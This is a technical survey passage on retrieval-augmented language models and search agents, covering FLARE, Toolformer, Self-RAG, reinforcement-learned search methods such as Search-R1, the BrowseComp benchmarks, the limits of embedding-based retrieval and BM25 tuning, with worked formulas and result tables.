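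On 2WikiMultihopQA, a GPT-3.5 model answered 28.2% of the questions correctly without retrieval, 39.4% with one search and 51.0% with FLARE. Most of FLARE's gain over one search came from the choice of query. When the system searched at every sentence, accuracy was 39.0% with the previous sentence as the query and 48.8% with the next one. The rest of the gain came from masking tokens the model was unsure of. Skipping searches for sentences the model was confident about saved effort, but accuracy on this benchmark stayed about level once the system searched for more than 60% of sentences.

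The 39.0% seems to contradict the IRCoT results, since IRCoT also searches with the previous sentence and did much better than a single search. But when Jiang and colleagues re-created that approach, they discarded the earlier documents at each new search. IRCoT keeps them, which may be why it did better.

FLARE's advantage was smaller on open-ended writing. It brought no significant gain on a benchmark of short dialogue replies or on one of long answers to open-ended questions. On the second benchmark, a single search didn't help either.

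### Toolformer: keep the calls that make text easier to predict

The methods so far don't change the model's weights. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to use tools, including a Wikipedia search and a calculator, without people marking where a tool would help. They prompted GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion weights, to insert possible tool calls into ordinary web text. They ran the calls and kept only those whose results made the following text easier to predict.

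They measured this with a loss, which is low when the model gives the actual text a high probability. For a call at position i,

Lᵢ(z) = −Σⱼ≥ᵢ wⱼ₋ᵢ log p(xⱼ | z, x₁…xⱼ₋₁),

where the x are the tokens of the text and z is any extra material that the model sees first. The weights w cover the next five tokens and shrink from 1/3 to 1/15, so that the call has to come just before the place where it helps. Call the loss L⁺ when z contains the call and its result. L⁻ is the loss with no call, or with the call but no result, whichever is smaller. The call stays in the training data only if

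L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that varies by tool. Including the call without its result in L⁻ matters because the wording of a query can itself give away the next words.

For instance, if a search result raises the probability of the next token from 0.01 to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the loss falls by (1/3) × log(0.9/0.01) = 1.5. With τ at 1, the filter keeps the call. The filter isn't perfect, since a search for "Fast train success" lowered the loss on a sentence by 0.92 even though it returned unrelated text about a 1971 pop single.

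Schick and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the surviving calls. When the model writes a call at run time, the software pauses it, inserts the result, and resumes generation. With Wikipedia search, Toolformer's accuracy on WebQuestions, a set of questions people asked online, was 26.3%, compared with 18.9% for the same model with its tools disabled. On Natural Questions, it was 17.7%, compared with 12.6%. GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger and had no tools, scored higher on both, at 29.0% and 22.6%.

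Toolformer would fail on the roller-coaster question. Its training calls were sampled independently, so none of its training examples had one call using the result of another. It also couldn't rephrase a failed query, and the experiments allowed only one call per question. It might find Mack Rides, but it would have to guess the country.

### Self-RAG: grade the passages and the answer

*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to judge its evidence as it writes, using special tokens added to its vocabulary. The model uses one kind of token to request a search, decline one or continue with the evidence it already has. It uses the others to grade whether a passage is relevant, whether the passage supports the sentence fully, partly or not at all, and how useful the answer is, from 1 to 5.

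To create training data, Self-RAG used GPT-4 to assign these grades to thousands of examples, then trained a smaller "critic" model to imitate it. The critic inserted grades, as special tokens, and retrieved passages into about 150,000 examples. The final model learned from these examples to write both the text and the tokens.

When the final model answers a question, the system compares the probabilities of the "search" and "don't search" tokens. It searches if "search" has more than a set share of their total, which was 20% for most tasks. The model then writes one candidate sentence for each passage, and the system scores each candidate:

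score = p(sentence) + 1.0 · s_rel + 1.0 · s_sup + 0.5 · s_use

Here s_rel is the probability of "relevant", and s_sup is the probability of "fully supported" plus half that of "partially supported". s_use is the probability-weighted average of the grades 1 to 5, which are scored as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

Suppose one passage leads to the candidate "Mack Rides built Lost Gravity", with a text probability of 0.3, a relevance of 0.9, a support of 0.85 and a usefulness of 0.8. Its score is 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.85 + 0.4 = 2.45. Another passage leads to "Intamin built Lost Gravity". The model rates this sentence as more probable, at 0.5, and equally useful, but rates the passage's relevance at 0.6 and its support at only 0.25. The score is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.4 = 1.75, so the better-supported sentence ranks higher. The system keeps the two best partial answers and repeats the process for the next sentence.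 Any further search uses the question and the sentence just written, so the second query includes the company's name.

The fairest baseline for Self-RAG is Llama 2 trained on the same questions and answers without the special tokens, with a standard search added. On PopQA questions about obscure subjects, the version of Self-RAG with 7 billion weights scored 54.9% and this baseline scored 48.7%. On ASQA, a benchmark of long answers with citations, Self-RAG's grading improved the citations but not the correctness of the answers. Its citation precision, which measures how well the cited passages support the claims, was 66.9 compared with the baseline's 5.0, while its correctness score was 30.0 compared with 31.0.

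### Four signals for when to search

IRCoT needs no signal because it always searches. Every other method depends on some sign that the model is missing a fact.

FLARE uses token probabilities to decide when to search. This adds little computation because the model already calculates them, but the software must have access to them. A low probability can also reflect uncertainty about wording, as when a model splits probability between "built" and "made" but assigns a high probability to one manufacturer.

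A model can decide whether to search by answering a question several times and checking whether the final answers agree. Yao and colleagues had PaLM reason through each question 21 times and switched to ReAct, which searches as it reasons, only if the most common answer came up in fewer than half of the samples. On FEVER this scored 64.6%, compared with 60.4% for taking the most common answer without searching and 60.9% for always using ReAct. On HotpotQA it scored less than a point higher than taking the most common answer. A related method, Rowen, also paraphrases or translates the question and searches if the answers differ. Checking for agreement would have triggered a search when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. But it misses errors that a model makes every time, and generating the extra answers multiplies the computation.

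Before the model starts, a separate classifier can decide how much to search. In *Adaptive-RAG*, Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to choose between no search, one search and an IRCoT-style loop for each question. They labelled each training question with the simplest option that had produced a correct answer. If all three had failed, they labelled questions from ordinary benchmarks with one search and those from multi-hop benchmarks with the loop. With GPT-3.5 across six benchmarks, the classifier matched the F1 of always using the loop (50.9) with 1.03 search steps per question instead of 2.81.

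However, the classifier's only input is the question, and the wording of the roller-coaster question doesn't show that it takes two searches. One search would be enough if the article about the ride named the country. The number of searches needed depends on the store's contents and the model's own knowledge, as well as on the question.

The last signal is the model's own statement, as in ReAct's thoughts and Self-RAG's tokens. The simplest version is to ask the model whether it knows the answer. Tang and colleagues consider these self-reports unreliable and agreement a more robust signal. Self-RAG's search token reflects what kind of text calls for evidence rather than Llama 2's own knowledge, because GPT-4 produced the original labels by judging whether documents would improve a response. Self-RAG's grades of its passages and answers can also be wrong. When asked who wrote *The Lie*, it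 retrieved a passage about Sam Harris's book *Lying*, gave Harris as the author, and marked the passage relevant and the answer fully supported.

These experiments used different models and questions, so their scores can't rank the four signals.

### How badly do models misjudge what they know?

Toolformer can be set to call tools more or less readily, which allows a direct check of whether it calls them when it needs them. When it called a tool only if a call was the most probable continuation, it did so on 40.3% of the items in T-REx, a test of simple facts. It scored 44.3% on the items it chose to answer without a tool, compared with 34.9% across all items with tools disabled, so it was using tools more often where it knew less. But on WebQuestions, with the same setting, it called a tool on only 8.5% of questions and scored 19.3%. When calls were made easier to trigger, it called a tool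 on 99.3% of questions and scored 26.3%. Toolformer's main results come from a still more permissive setting, in which it used a tool almost every time, so they show the value of searching more than the value of deciding when to search.

Adaptive-RAG's classifier erred in the other direction, often searching when no search was needed. It chose the right category for 54.5% of all questions, but for only 30.5% of those that needed no search. Enlarging it from 60 million weights to 770 million improved its overall accuracy by about a percentage point. Jeong and colleagues calculated that, with GPT-3.5, a perfect classifier would raise F1 from 50.9 to 62.8 and reduce the average number of search steps to 0.5. No real system could reach this, since it would require knowing in advance which strategy will succeed, but the gap suggests that better decisions could improve accuracy as well as save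 time.

By 2026, developers were using reinforcement learning to train models to search, rewarding them for correct final answers. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model trained this way searched unnecessarily. By step 50 of training, the model was searching on almost every question, and eventually about half of its searches came after it had already found sufficient evidence. Meanwhile, the share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Adding a fixed penalty for each search made the model avoid searches it needed, and its accuracy collapsed around step 250.

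SAAS has the model answer each training question several times with search turned off to test what it knows. It then penalises any search on questions the model can answer alone, and surplus searches on the others. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, SAAS averaged 0.97 searches per question and 48.7% accuracy over seven benchmarks. HiPRAG, a competing method from the same year, averaged 2.19 searches and 49.8% accuracy. The accuracy gap was much larger on one benchmark, Natural Questions, where SAAS scored 47.8% and HiPRAG 56.0%. These are small models, so their rates of needless searching may not carry over to the much larger ones behind current commercial agents.

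A system also gets little feedback on these decisions. Tang and colleagues point out that it produces an answer both when it searches unnecessarily and when it skips a search it needed, and that finding out whether the choice was wrong requires running the alternative as well.

### When one search is the better choice

Jeong and colleagues' results for a model with 3 billion weights show where repeated searching helps. All the searches used BM25, and the repeated searches followed the IRCoT method. The last column gives the time per question as a multiple of the time for one search.

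| Benchmark | F1, one search | F1, repeated searches | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 39.3 | 35.6 | 9.0 |
| Natural Questions | 47.3 | 47.8 | 10.2 |
| TriviaQA | 62.4 | 62.4 | 9.2 |
| MuSiQue | 22.8 | 31.9 | 7.6 |
| HotpotQA | 46.2 | 56.5 | 9.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 47.9 | 58.9 | 7.4 |

On the first three benchmarks, where one passage usually contains the answer, repeated searching took about nine or ten times as long as a single search and raised the score by half a point at most. On SQuAD it lowered the score. On the last three, which are multi-hop benchmarks, it added 9 to 11 points. A single search is therefore the better choice when the question already contains the words needed to find the answer and one passage is likely to state it, as when a help desk answers questions about opening hours.

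Searching once can be worse than not searching at all, because irrelevant passages can distract a model from something it already knows. Asai and colleagues found that adding a standard search raised ChatGPT's accuracy on PopQA questions about obscure subjects from 29.3% to 50.8% but lowered it on TriviaQA from 74.3% to 65.7%. One search also lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6% in Jiang and colleagues' experiments on StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions such as whether a pear would sink in water.

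A system should search every time if it answers questions about a company's private files or must cite a source for every answer. For the citation benchmark, Asai and colleagues set Self-RAG's search threshold to zero, which made it search regardless of how confident it was.

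## Can a model learn to search by trial and error?

ReAct used six examples in a prompt to show a model how to search, and Self-RAG trained a model on labels that GPT-4 had written. In reinforcement learning, a model instead attempts a task many times and receives a number, called a reward, for each attempt. Training then adjusts the weights so that actions in high-reward attempts become more likely and those in low-reward attempts less likely.

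### WebGPT learned from people

In 2021, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI introduced WebGPT, which gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could send a query to Bing, follow a link, scroll, and copy a passage to cite in its answer. It first learned to imitate about 6,000 recorded demonstrations of people using the same browser to answer questions, mostly from a Reddit forum. People also compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer.

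The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one that the reward model scored highest. Human judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with the reward model, but it helped less than choosing the best of many answers. Both methods required people to first demonstrate browsing and judge thousands of answers.

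### Search-R1: a reward for the right answer

The method in *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) needs only a search engine and a set of questions with known answers, so it requires neither kind of human work.

The prompt tells the model to reason first, to write a query between two search markers if it lacks some knowledge, and to put its final answer between two answer markers. When the model writes the marker that closes a query, the software pauses the model, runs the search and inserts the three best passages into the text. The model then continues writing. Researchers call one complete attempt, including the inserted passages, a rollout. It ends when the model gives an answer or has taken four actions.

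In one example, the question was where the singer behind the fragrance Curious was born. A model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine wrongly identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered Houston. Search-R1 searched for the fragrance and found that the singer was Britney Spears, then searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It ran a third search, for the location of McComb, although it already had the answer.

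The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches an accepted one and 0 otherwise. Nothing in it refers to the searches. Training looks for the weights θ that maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ(y | x; R) ‖ π_ref(y | x; R)),

where x is a question, y a rollout, r its reward and R the search engine. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities π_θ move away from those of the starting model, π_ref. It keeps the model from drifting too far in pursuit of reward, though with β at 0.001 it is a light restraint.

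A reward of 1 means more on a hard question than on an easy one, so training needs a standard of comparison. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of two algorithms that Jin and colleagues tested, samples several rollouts for the same question and gives each an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of five rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 1.22 and each wrong one gets −0.82. Every token the model wrote in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The other algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. PPO learned more slowly than GRPO, but with GRPO the reward sometimes collapsed late in training, so Jin and colleagues used PPO for their main results.

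Both algorithms also limit the size of each update. For a token at position t, let ρₜ be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The contribution of that token to the objective is

min(ρₜ Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ),

where "clip" keeps ρₜ within the stated range and ε is 0.2. For a token with an advantage of 1.22, the contribution stops growing once its probability has risen by 20%.

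### Why training ignores the retrieved text

A rollout mixes the model's own words with passages from Wikipedia. If training applied the objective to every token, a correct answer would also push the model towards predicting the wording of the retrieved passages. A query may be five words long and the retrieved passages up to 500 tokens, so much of the update could train the model to imitate Wikipedia.

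Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved tokens. The model still reads the passages, but the objective averages only over tokens that the model wrote. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 43.1% with masking and 34.3% without it. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it was 30.3% with masking and 26.2% without it. The smaller model did slightly worse with masking on two multi-hop benchmarks, but on one of them, Bamboogle, the difference was two questions out of 125.

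### What the 41% and 20% gains compare

Jin and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5 on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, then tested them on those two benchmarks and five others: TriviaQA, PopQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. E5, a dense retriever, searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table gives the average percentage of exact matches. A base model has had only the first stage of training, and an instruct model has also learned to follow instructions.

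| Method | 3 billion weights | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 13.4 | 18.1 | 22.7 |
| RAG with one search | 27.0 | 30.4 | 28.1 |
| IRCoT | 18.1 | 23.9 | 22.1 |
| Reinforcement learning without search, base model | 22.9 | 27.6 | 35.7 |
| Search-R1, base model | 30.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 |
| Search-R1, instruct model | 32.5 | 38.5 | 43.3 |

The paper reports average relative improvements of 41% for the 7-billion-weight model and 20% for the 3-billion-weight model over "various RAG baselines". These figures match the gains over only one baseline, RAG with a single search. The larger model scored 43.1, about 1.42 times the baseline's 30.4, and the smaller model scored 32.5, 1.20 times the baseline's 27.0. Those are gains of 12.7 and 5.5 percentage points. Against IRCoT, the relative gain would be about 80% at both sizes.

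Both figures also use the better version of Search-R1 at each size, which was the base model at 7 billion parameters and the instruct model at 3 billion. The 7-billion instruct model improved on RAG by 27%, and the 3-billion base model by 12%.

Search-R1 was trained on questions from two of these benchmarks, but the RAG baseline wasn't trained on any of them. The model trained by reinforcement learning without search is a better control because it was trained on the same questions as Search-R1. Search-R1's base version outperformed this control by 15.5 points at 7 billion weights and 12.2 points at 14 billion, so search clearly helped. But at 14 billion weights, the control also outperformed RAG by 7.6 points, so part of Search-R1's advantage over RAG probably comes from the training itself.

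Jin and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with one, three or five passages per search, and three worked best. Average accuracy was 37.5% with one passage, 43.1% with three and 40.0% with five. The researchers suggest that a single passage often lacks the necessary evidence, while five bring in irrelevant text that may teach the model to rely less on what it retrieves.

### ReSearch and the problem of collapse

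*ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models in much the same way, also with masking, but used only questions from MuSiQue. The reward is the answer's F1 score, which gives partial credit, and a completely wrong answer still gets 0.1 if the rollout follows the required format. The 7-billion-parameter instruct model beat the best prompted baseline by 9 to 20 percentage points on four multi-hop benchmarks. Three of these were not in the training data, so what the model learned about searching carried over to other question sets.

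The differences between Search-R1 and ReSearch seem to matter little. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using the same 3-billion-parameter instruct model, retriever and training data. Search-R1 averaged 33.6% and ReSearch 33.1%.

Li and colleagues also investigated why training with GRPO collapses. Some tokens, such as the words of a sensible first query, appear in both correct and wrong rollouts. The wrong rollouts can drive such a token's probability so low that ρₜ approaches zero. The update from a correct rollout is proportional to ρₜ, so it vanishes too, and the model can't recover the query. Li and colleagues added a penalty when a token from a correct rollout becomes less probable. This raised the average to 44.2%, compared with Search-R1's published 33.6%. That gap probably overstates the effect, because other researchers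 have since obtained 37.4% by training Search-R1 at the same size.

### Which search deserves the credit?

GRPO gives every query in a rollout the same advantage, whether or not the query helped. Suppose a model makes two attempts at the question about where Lost Gravity was manufactured. In one, it finds that Mack Rides built the ride but then names the wrong country. In the other, it finds nothing useful. Both attempts earn a reward of zero. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) points out that if every rollout in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero, and training ignores any progress that some rollouts made.

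A lucky guess causes the opposite error. If the model correctly answers "Germany" from its weights after a useless search, training makes the useless search more likely.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, worked out when GRPO favours finding evidence. Take n rollouts for one question. Let p be the share that retrieved a passage containing the answer, and let Δ be the accuracy of those rollouts minus the accuracy of the others. With σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the advantages of the rollouts that found the evidence add up to

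n · p · (1 − p) · Δ / σ.

Suppose that three of five rollouts find the passage and two of those three answer correctly. If one of the other two rollouts guesses correctly, the advantages of the three that found the passage sum to +0.41, and training favours finding it. If both guess correctly, the sum is −1.0, and training discourages the rollouts that found the passage because they were less accurate than the guesses.

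Liu and colleagues found signs of this in a 3-billion-parameter model trained with Search-R1. Training raised its accuracy on all seven benchmarks, but the share of its correct answers that had support in the retrieved text fell from 84.0% to 42.9% on Bamboogle and from 88.3% to 71.8% on MuSiQue. The model was increasingly answering from its weights. These declines don't show in the average over all seven benchmarks, which rose slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9%. The measure is rough, because it counts an answer as supported if the same words appear anywhere in the retrieved passages.

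To correct the problem, Liu and colleagues adjust each token's advantage by up to 10%. The search that first finds the answer gets more credit, and later searches get less. A wrong answer gets more of the blame if the evidence was there, and a correct answer gets less credit if the model skipped evidence it could have found. Average accuracy rose from 37.4% to 43.1%, and the supported share rose to 93.4%.

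Where training applies the extra credit also matters. Huang and colleagues built 14,000 training questions with the supporting passages marked, which let them measure how much of the required evidence each search found. Outcome reward alone gave a 4-billion-parameter model an average F1 of 51.25. Adding a bonus for evidence to the reward for the whole rollout raised this to 52.64, and giving the credit only to the query that found the evidence raised it to 54.34. The improvement seems to come from better searching. On a separate set of questions, the model trained with query-level credit retrieved more of the evidence but answered about as well as the other model when both had found the same amount.

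A different solution is to train planning and searching separately. *APEX-Searcher* (Chen, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to break a question into smaller ones, rewarding it for how well its plan matches a human-written one. It then teaches searching by having a model imitate successful examples. A bad search therefore doesn't lower the reward for a good plan, but the method needs both the human-written plans and the examples.

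### Scoring each search

A process reward scores the steps of an attempt, whereas an outcome reward scores only its result. *StepSearch* (2025), for example, rewards a search when it finds new material from a list of required documents and penalizes repetition. Someone first has to identify those documents for every training question. *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring how much the retrieved text raises the model's confidence in the correct answer.

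After each search, the system calculates the probability that the model would give to the correct answer a*. It then swaps the latest search results for results from unrelated questions and calculates the probability again, using three random sets. The score for search t, which Liang and colleagues call information gain, is

IGₜ = log p(a* | real results) − average of log p(a* | random results),

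where the logarithms are averages per token of the answer. They use random results because removing the text altogether would also shorten the input, which affects the probabilities for reasons unrelated to the search. When they tried that simpler comparison, accuracy was no higher than without the process reward.

In one example, the model must identify the father of the father of modern experimental psychology. It searches for the father of experimental psychology and finds a passage about Wilhelm Wundt that also names his father, Maximilian. The log-probability of "Maximilian Wundt" is −1.82 with this passage and −3.54 on average with random passages. The difference, 1.72, is the information gain, which means the passage makes each token of the answer about 5.6 times as probable.

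The raw information gain score can be misleading when the model can already answer the question without searching. For a question about when the Eiffel Tower was completed, a sensible query returned a passage that mentioned both 1887 and 1889. The passage lowered the model's confidence in 1889, so the query scored −0.24. The system therefore treats any score between −0.5 and 0.5 as zero.

It also multiplies negative scores by 0.1. When Liang and colleagues applied negative scores at full strength, the model learned to avoid them by searching less, and average accuracy fell from 43.0% to 39.1%. Scores above 3 are compressed so that a few extreme values can't dominate training.

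Finally, the system multiplies the score by 0.3, divides it by the number of tokens in the query, and adds the result to each query token's advantage. For a ten-token query with a score of 1.72, this adds about 0.05 per token. Without the division, the model learned to write needlessly long queries because they received a larger total.

The process reward raised the average for a 3-billion-parameter base model from 40.3% to 43.0%. The largest improvement was on Bamboogle, from 34.1% to 39.0%. Calculating the reward added about 6% to training time and did not slow down answering. But the reward can undervalue a necessary first step. A passage that names Mack Rides earns credit only if it makes "Germany" more probable, and a model with no prior information about the company may not connect the two until its next search.

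### Learning when to stop

An outcome reward also does not discourage extra searches, since a correct answer earns a reward of 1 whether the model searched once or four times. SAAS, described earlier, penalises searches on questions that the model can answer without searching. *AutoSearch* (2026) instead looks for the point in each rollout at which the model has enough evidence to answer.

In *AutoSearch*, Sun, Chong and colleagues (2026) first made untrained models search a fixed number of times. On Natural Questions, a 14-billion-parameter model came close to its best accuracy after one search. On Bamboogle, it needed three, and further searches made its answers worse. The best number also depended on the model, since a 7-billion-parameter model did best on Bamboogle after two searches.

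During training, AutoSearch has the model write a provisional answer after every search. The sufficient depth, t, is the number of searches the model has made when this answer is first correct. Each search up to that point receives a reward of about 0.4/t − 0.05, and each later one usually receives −0.1. If one search is enough, it receives 0.35. If the model needs two, each receives 0.15, and a third usually receives −0.1. When no provisional answer is correct, each search receives 0.025, which still encourages the model to keep searching. AutoSearch also rewards searches that bring the provisional answer closer to the correct one.

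With 7 billion parameters, AutoSearch averaged 48.0% exact matches over six benchmarks with 1.27 searches per question. The base version of Search-R1 averaged 46.8% with 2.36 searches. AutoSearch was, however, a point less accurate on HotpotQA. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, removing the reward for stopping increased the average number of searches from 1.36 to 3.28 and lowered accuracy by one point.

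Search counts from different papers are hard to compare. On HotpotQA, the 7-billion-parameter instruct version of Search-R1 made 2.43 searches per question in Sun and colleagues' tests, but 1.19 when Tang and colleagues tested it alongside SAAS. Needless searching remains common even after training against it. Search-R1 searched on 82.8% of the questions it could answer from its weights, and SAAS on 45.9%.

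### Research agents on the live web

All of these experiments used fairly small models, and most had them search a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Commercial "deep research" agents search the live web, often over many steps, and write reports with citations. OpenAI trained its Deep Research agent, introduced in February 2025, with reinforcement learning on difficult browsing tasks.

Two months later, Wei, Sun and colleagues at OpenAI published *BrowseComp*, a benchmark of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. A question might describe a person through several obscure facts, each of which fits many people. GPT-4o with web browsing answered 1.9% of the questions correctly, and Deep Research answered 51.5%. A search tool alone was clearly not enough to do well, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training to search, because Deep Research also used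 a stronger reasoning model. Newer agents have since scored much higher, so these figures don't reflect what agents can do at the end of 2026.

An agent's score on the live web can rise because answers leak. OpenAI encrypts the BrowseComp questions and answers it distributes, but anyone can decrypt them and post them where an agent may find them. The web also changes between tests, so two agents tested months apart don't search the same material. BrowseComp-Plus avoids this by using a fixed collection of documents.

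The percentage of correct answers also doesn't measure how much computation an agent used. In OpenAI's tests, Deep Research answered more questions correctly when it used more computation, and choosing among many attempts at the same question raised accuracy further. An agent that scores a few points higher than another may have made many times as many searches.

BrowseComp grades only the final answer, so it can miss answers that the sources don't support. In Liu and colleagues' results, a 3-billion-parameter model became more accurate on Bamboogle, but more than half of its correct answers had no support in the text it had retrieved. To evaluate a research report, a grader would also have to open the cited pages and check that they support the report's claims.

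## Which search tools should an agent be given?

A model can only use the search tools that its harness offers, however it learned to search. For each tool, the harness gives the model a name, a short description and the accepted inputs. The harness designer decides which search method each tool uses, how many results it returns and how much of each document the model sees. In the experiments below, such choices changed a single model's accuracy by more than 15 percentage points.

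### A fixed collection for comparing tools

Commercial search engines rank pages by undisclosed methods, which makes it hard to tell how much of an agent's performance comes from its search tool. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem, and the problem of a changing web, by using a fixed collection of documents for 830 of the BrowseComp questions. OpenAI's o3 model proposed web pages that supported each clue in a question, and 14 students spent over 400 hours checking them and looking for replacements. To make the search harder, the researchers added misleading pages that Google returned for parts of each question. The collection has 100,195 documents, averaging about 5,200 words each.

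Their search tool returns five documents per query and shows only the first 512 tokens of each. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer is not in the first 512 tokens of any document known to contain it, so an agent can find the right document without seeing the answer.

With this tool, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly using BM25 and 70.1% using Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a dense retriever with 8 billion weights. The gap was wider for GPT-4.1, which scored 14.6% with BM25 and 35.4% with the dense retriever. Both models also made slightly fewer searches with the dense retriever. These figures support giving an agent a dense retriever, although dense retrieval has its own weaknesses and later work with the same collection found that the BM25 tool had been badly set up.

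### What one vector per document can return

Most dense retrievers represent each document with a single vector, which limits the sets of documents a search can return. Suppose four documents have vectors pointing north, east, south and west on a flat map, and each search returns the top two. A query pointing north-east returns the north and east documents, and queries in other directions return other neighbouring pairs. No query can return north and south together, or east and west, because moving towards one means moving away from the other, so only four of the six possible pairs are available. A third dimension removes the problem for these four documents, because their vectors can then point to the corners of a triangular pyramid, where every pair is adjacent.

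Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, give a general lower bound on the number of dimensions. They take vectors of length 1 and require every relevant document to score at least 2γ higher than every irrelevant one, where γ is a safety margin. If some query must exist for every possible set of k documents out of n, the number of dimensions d must satisfy

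d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The proof works by packing. Two queries that return different sets must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ drawn around the query vectors don't overlap. All the balls fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

With a margin of 0.1 and a million documents, embeddings need at least 12 dimensions to return every possible pair and at least 425 to return every possible set of 100. For sets of 1,000, they need at least 3,296, close to the 4,096 dimensions of the largest embeddings in research use. Weller and colleagues needed several times these minimums even when they adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers, with no language involved.

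The LIMIT test uses very simple sentences. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that a named person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one thing, such as apples. Each query has two correct answers from the same group of 46 people, and the queries cover nearly every pair in the group. Leading embedding models found fewer than 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results, while BM25 came close to a perfect score.

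Twelve dimensions are enough to represent every pair of the 46 documents, so the dimension limit doesn't explain this failure. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document vectors fixed and used the known answers to calculate the best possible vector for each query. On nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT, such a vector would retrieve at least 95% of the relevant documents. The networks that turn queries into vectors rarely retrieved more than 50%. After training on some of the LIMIT queries, one model answered those perfectly but found only 6.8% of the correct documents for new queries, although it had seen all 46 documents during training. The document vectors usually allow accurate search, and the harder problem is learning to turn a query into the right vector. A better training method might narrow the gap.

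Multi-vector retrieval avoids much of the difficulty by storing a vector for every token. To score a document, the system takes each query token, finds its highest dot product with any token in the document, and adds up these maximums:

score(q, p) = Σᵢ maxⱼ hᵢ · vⱼ,

where h are the query's token vectors and v the document's. The word "apples" in a query can therefore match "apples" in a long list directly, without competing with the rest of the list for space in one vector. In Wikum and colleagues' test, a model of this kind found 99.8% of the correct documents for new LIMIT queries. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, constructed search tasks that require single vectors of exponential size but multi-vector embeddings of only polynomial size. The drawback is storage, since a passage of 500 tokens needs hundreds of vectors instead of one.

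LIMIT favours word matching because the queries and documents use the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small, 46-document version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and it did worse than most of the embedding models. A Qwen3 embedding model's score fell by 38.9%.

### Pi-Serini: BM25 with tools for browsing and reading

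*Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) returns to BM25 on BrowseComp-Plus and gives the agent three tools instead of one. The search tool retrieves up to 1,000 documents, stores the ranking and shows excerpts from the top five. A browsing tool shows more of the stored ranking without running a new search, and a reading tool opens a chosen document one section at a time. After 210 seconds the harness blocks the tools and tells the model to answer, and it stops the run at 300 seconds.

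Hsu and colleagues regraded the answers from the original BrowseComp-Plus experiments with a different judge model, which changed the scores slightly. Under the new grading, GPT-5's original answers scored 58.3% with BM25 and 73.0% with the dense retriever. With Pi-Serini's tools and BM25, GPT-5 scored 74.6%, and the cost of running the benchmark fell from about $400 to $95. GPT-5.5 reached 83.1%.

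Much of the improvement came from BM25's settings. A word that appears f times in a document contributes its rarity weight multiplied by

f · (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ · (1 − b + b · L / L̄)),

where L is the document's length and L̄ the average length. The setting k₁ controls how quickly repetitions of a word stop adding to the score, and b controls how strongly BM25 corrects for length. With the default k₁ of 0.9, ten mentions in a document of average length count for 1.7 times as much as one mention. With the 25 that Hsu and colleagues used, they count for 7.4 times as much. This suits long documents, where a single mention may be incidental but ten suggest that the document is about the subject. They also raised b from 0.4 to 1, which applies the full correction for length. In a test on 100 questions with GPT-5.4, the new settings raised accuracy from 64% to 82%.

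Hsu and colleagues chose these settings using 100 of the benchmark's 830 queries, and their main results cover all 830. The overlap probably has little effect on the score, since they tuned only two numbers and a k₁ of 16 worked about as well as 25. Still, they had no separate set of questions to confirm the gain, and the settings may not suit a collection of short documents.

The experiment also doesn't show that BM25 is as good as dense retrieval. GPT-5 with tuned BM25 and three tools did about as well as GPT-5 with a dense retriever and one simple tool, but Pi-Serini changed the settings, the tools and the stopping rule together. Hsu and colleagues never ran a dense retriever with the new tools, and it might have improved with them too.

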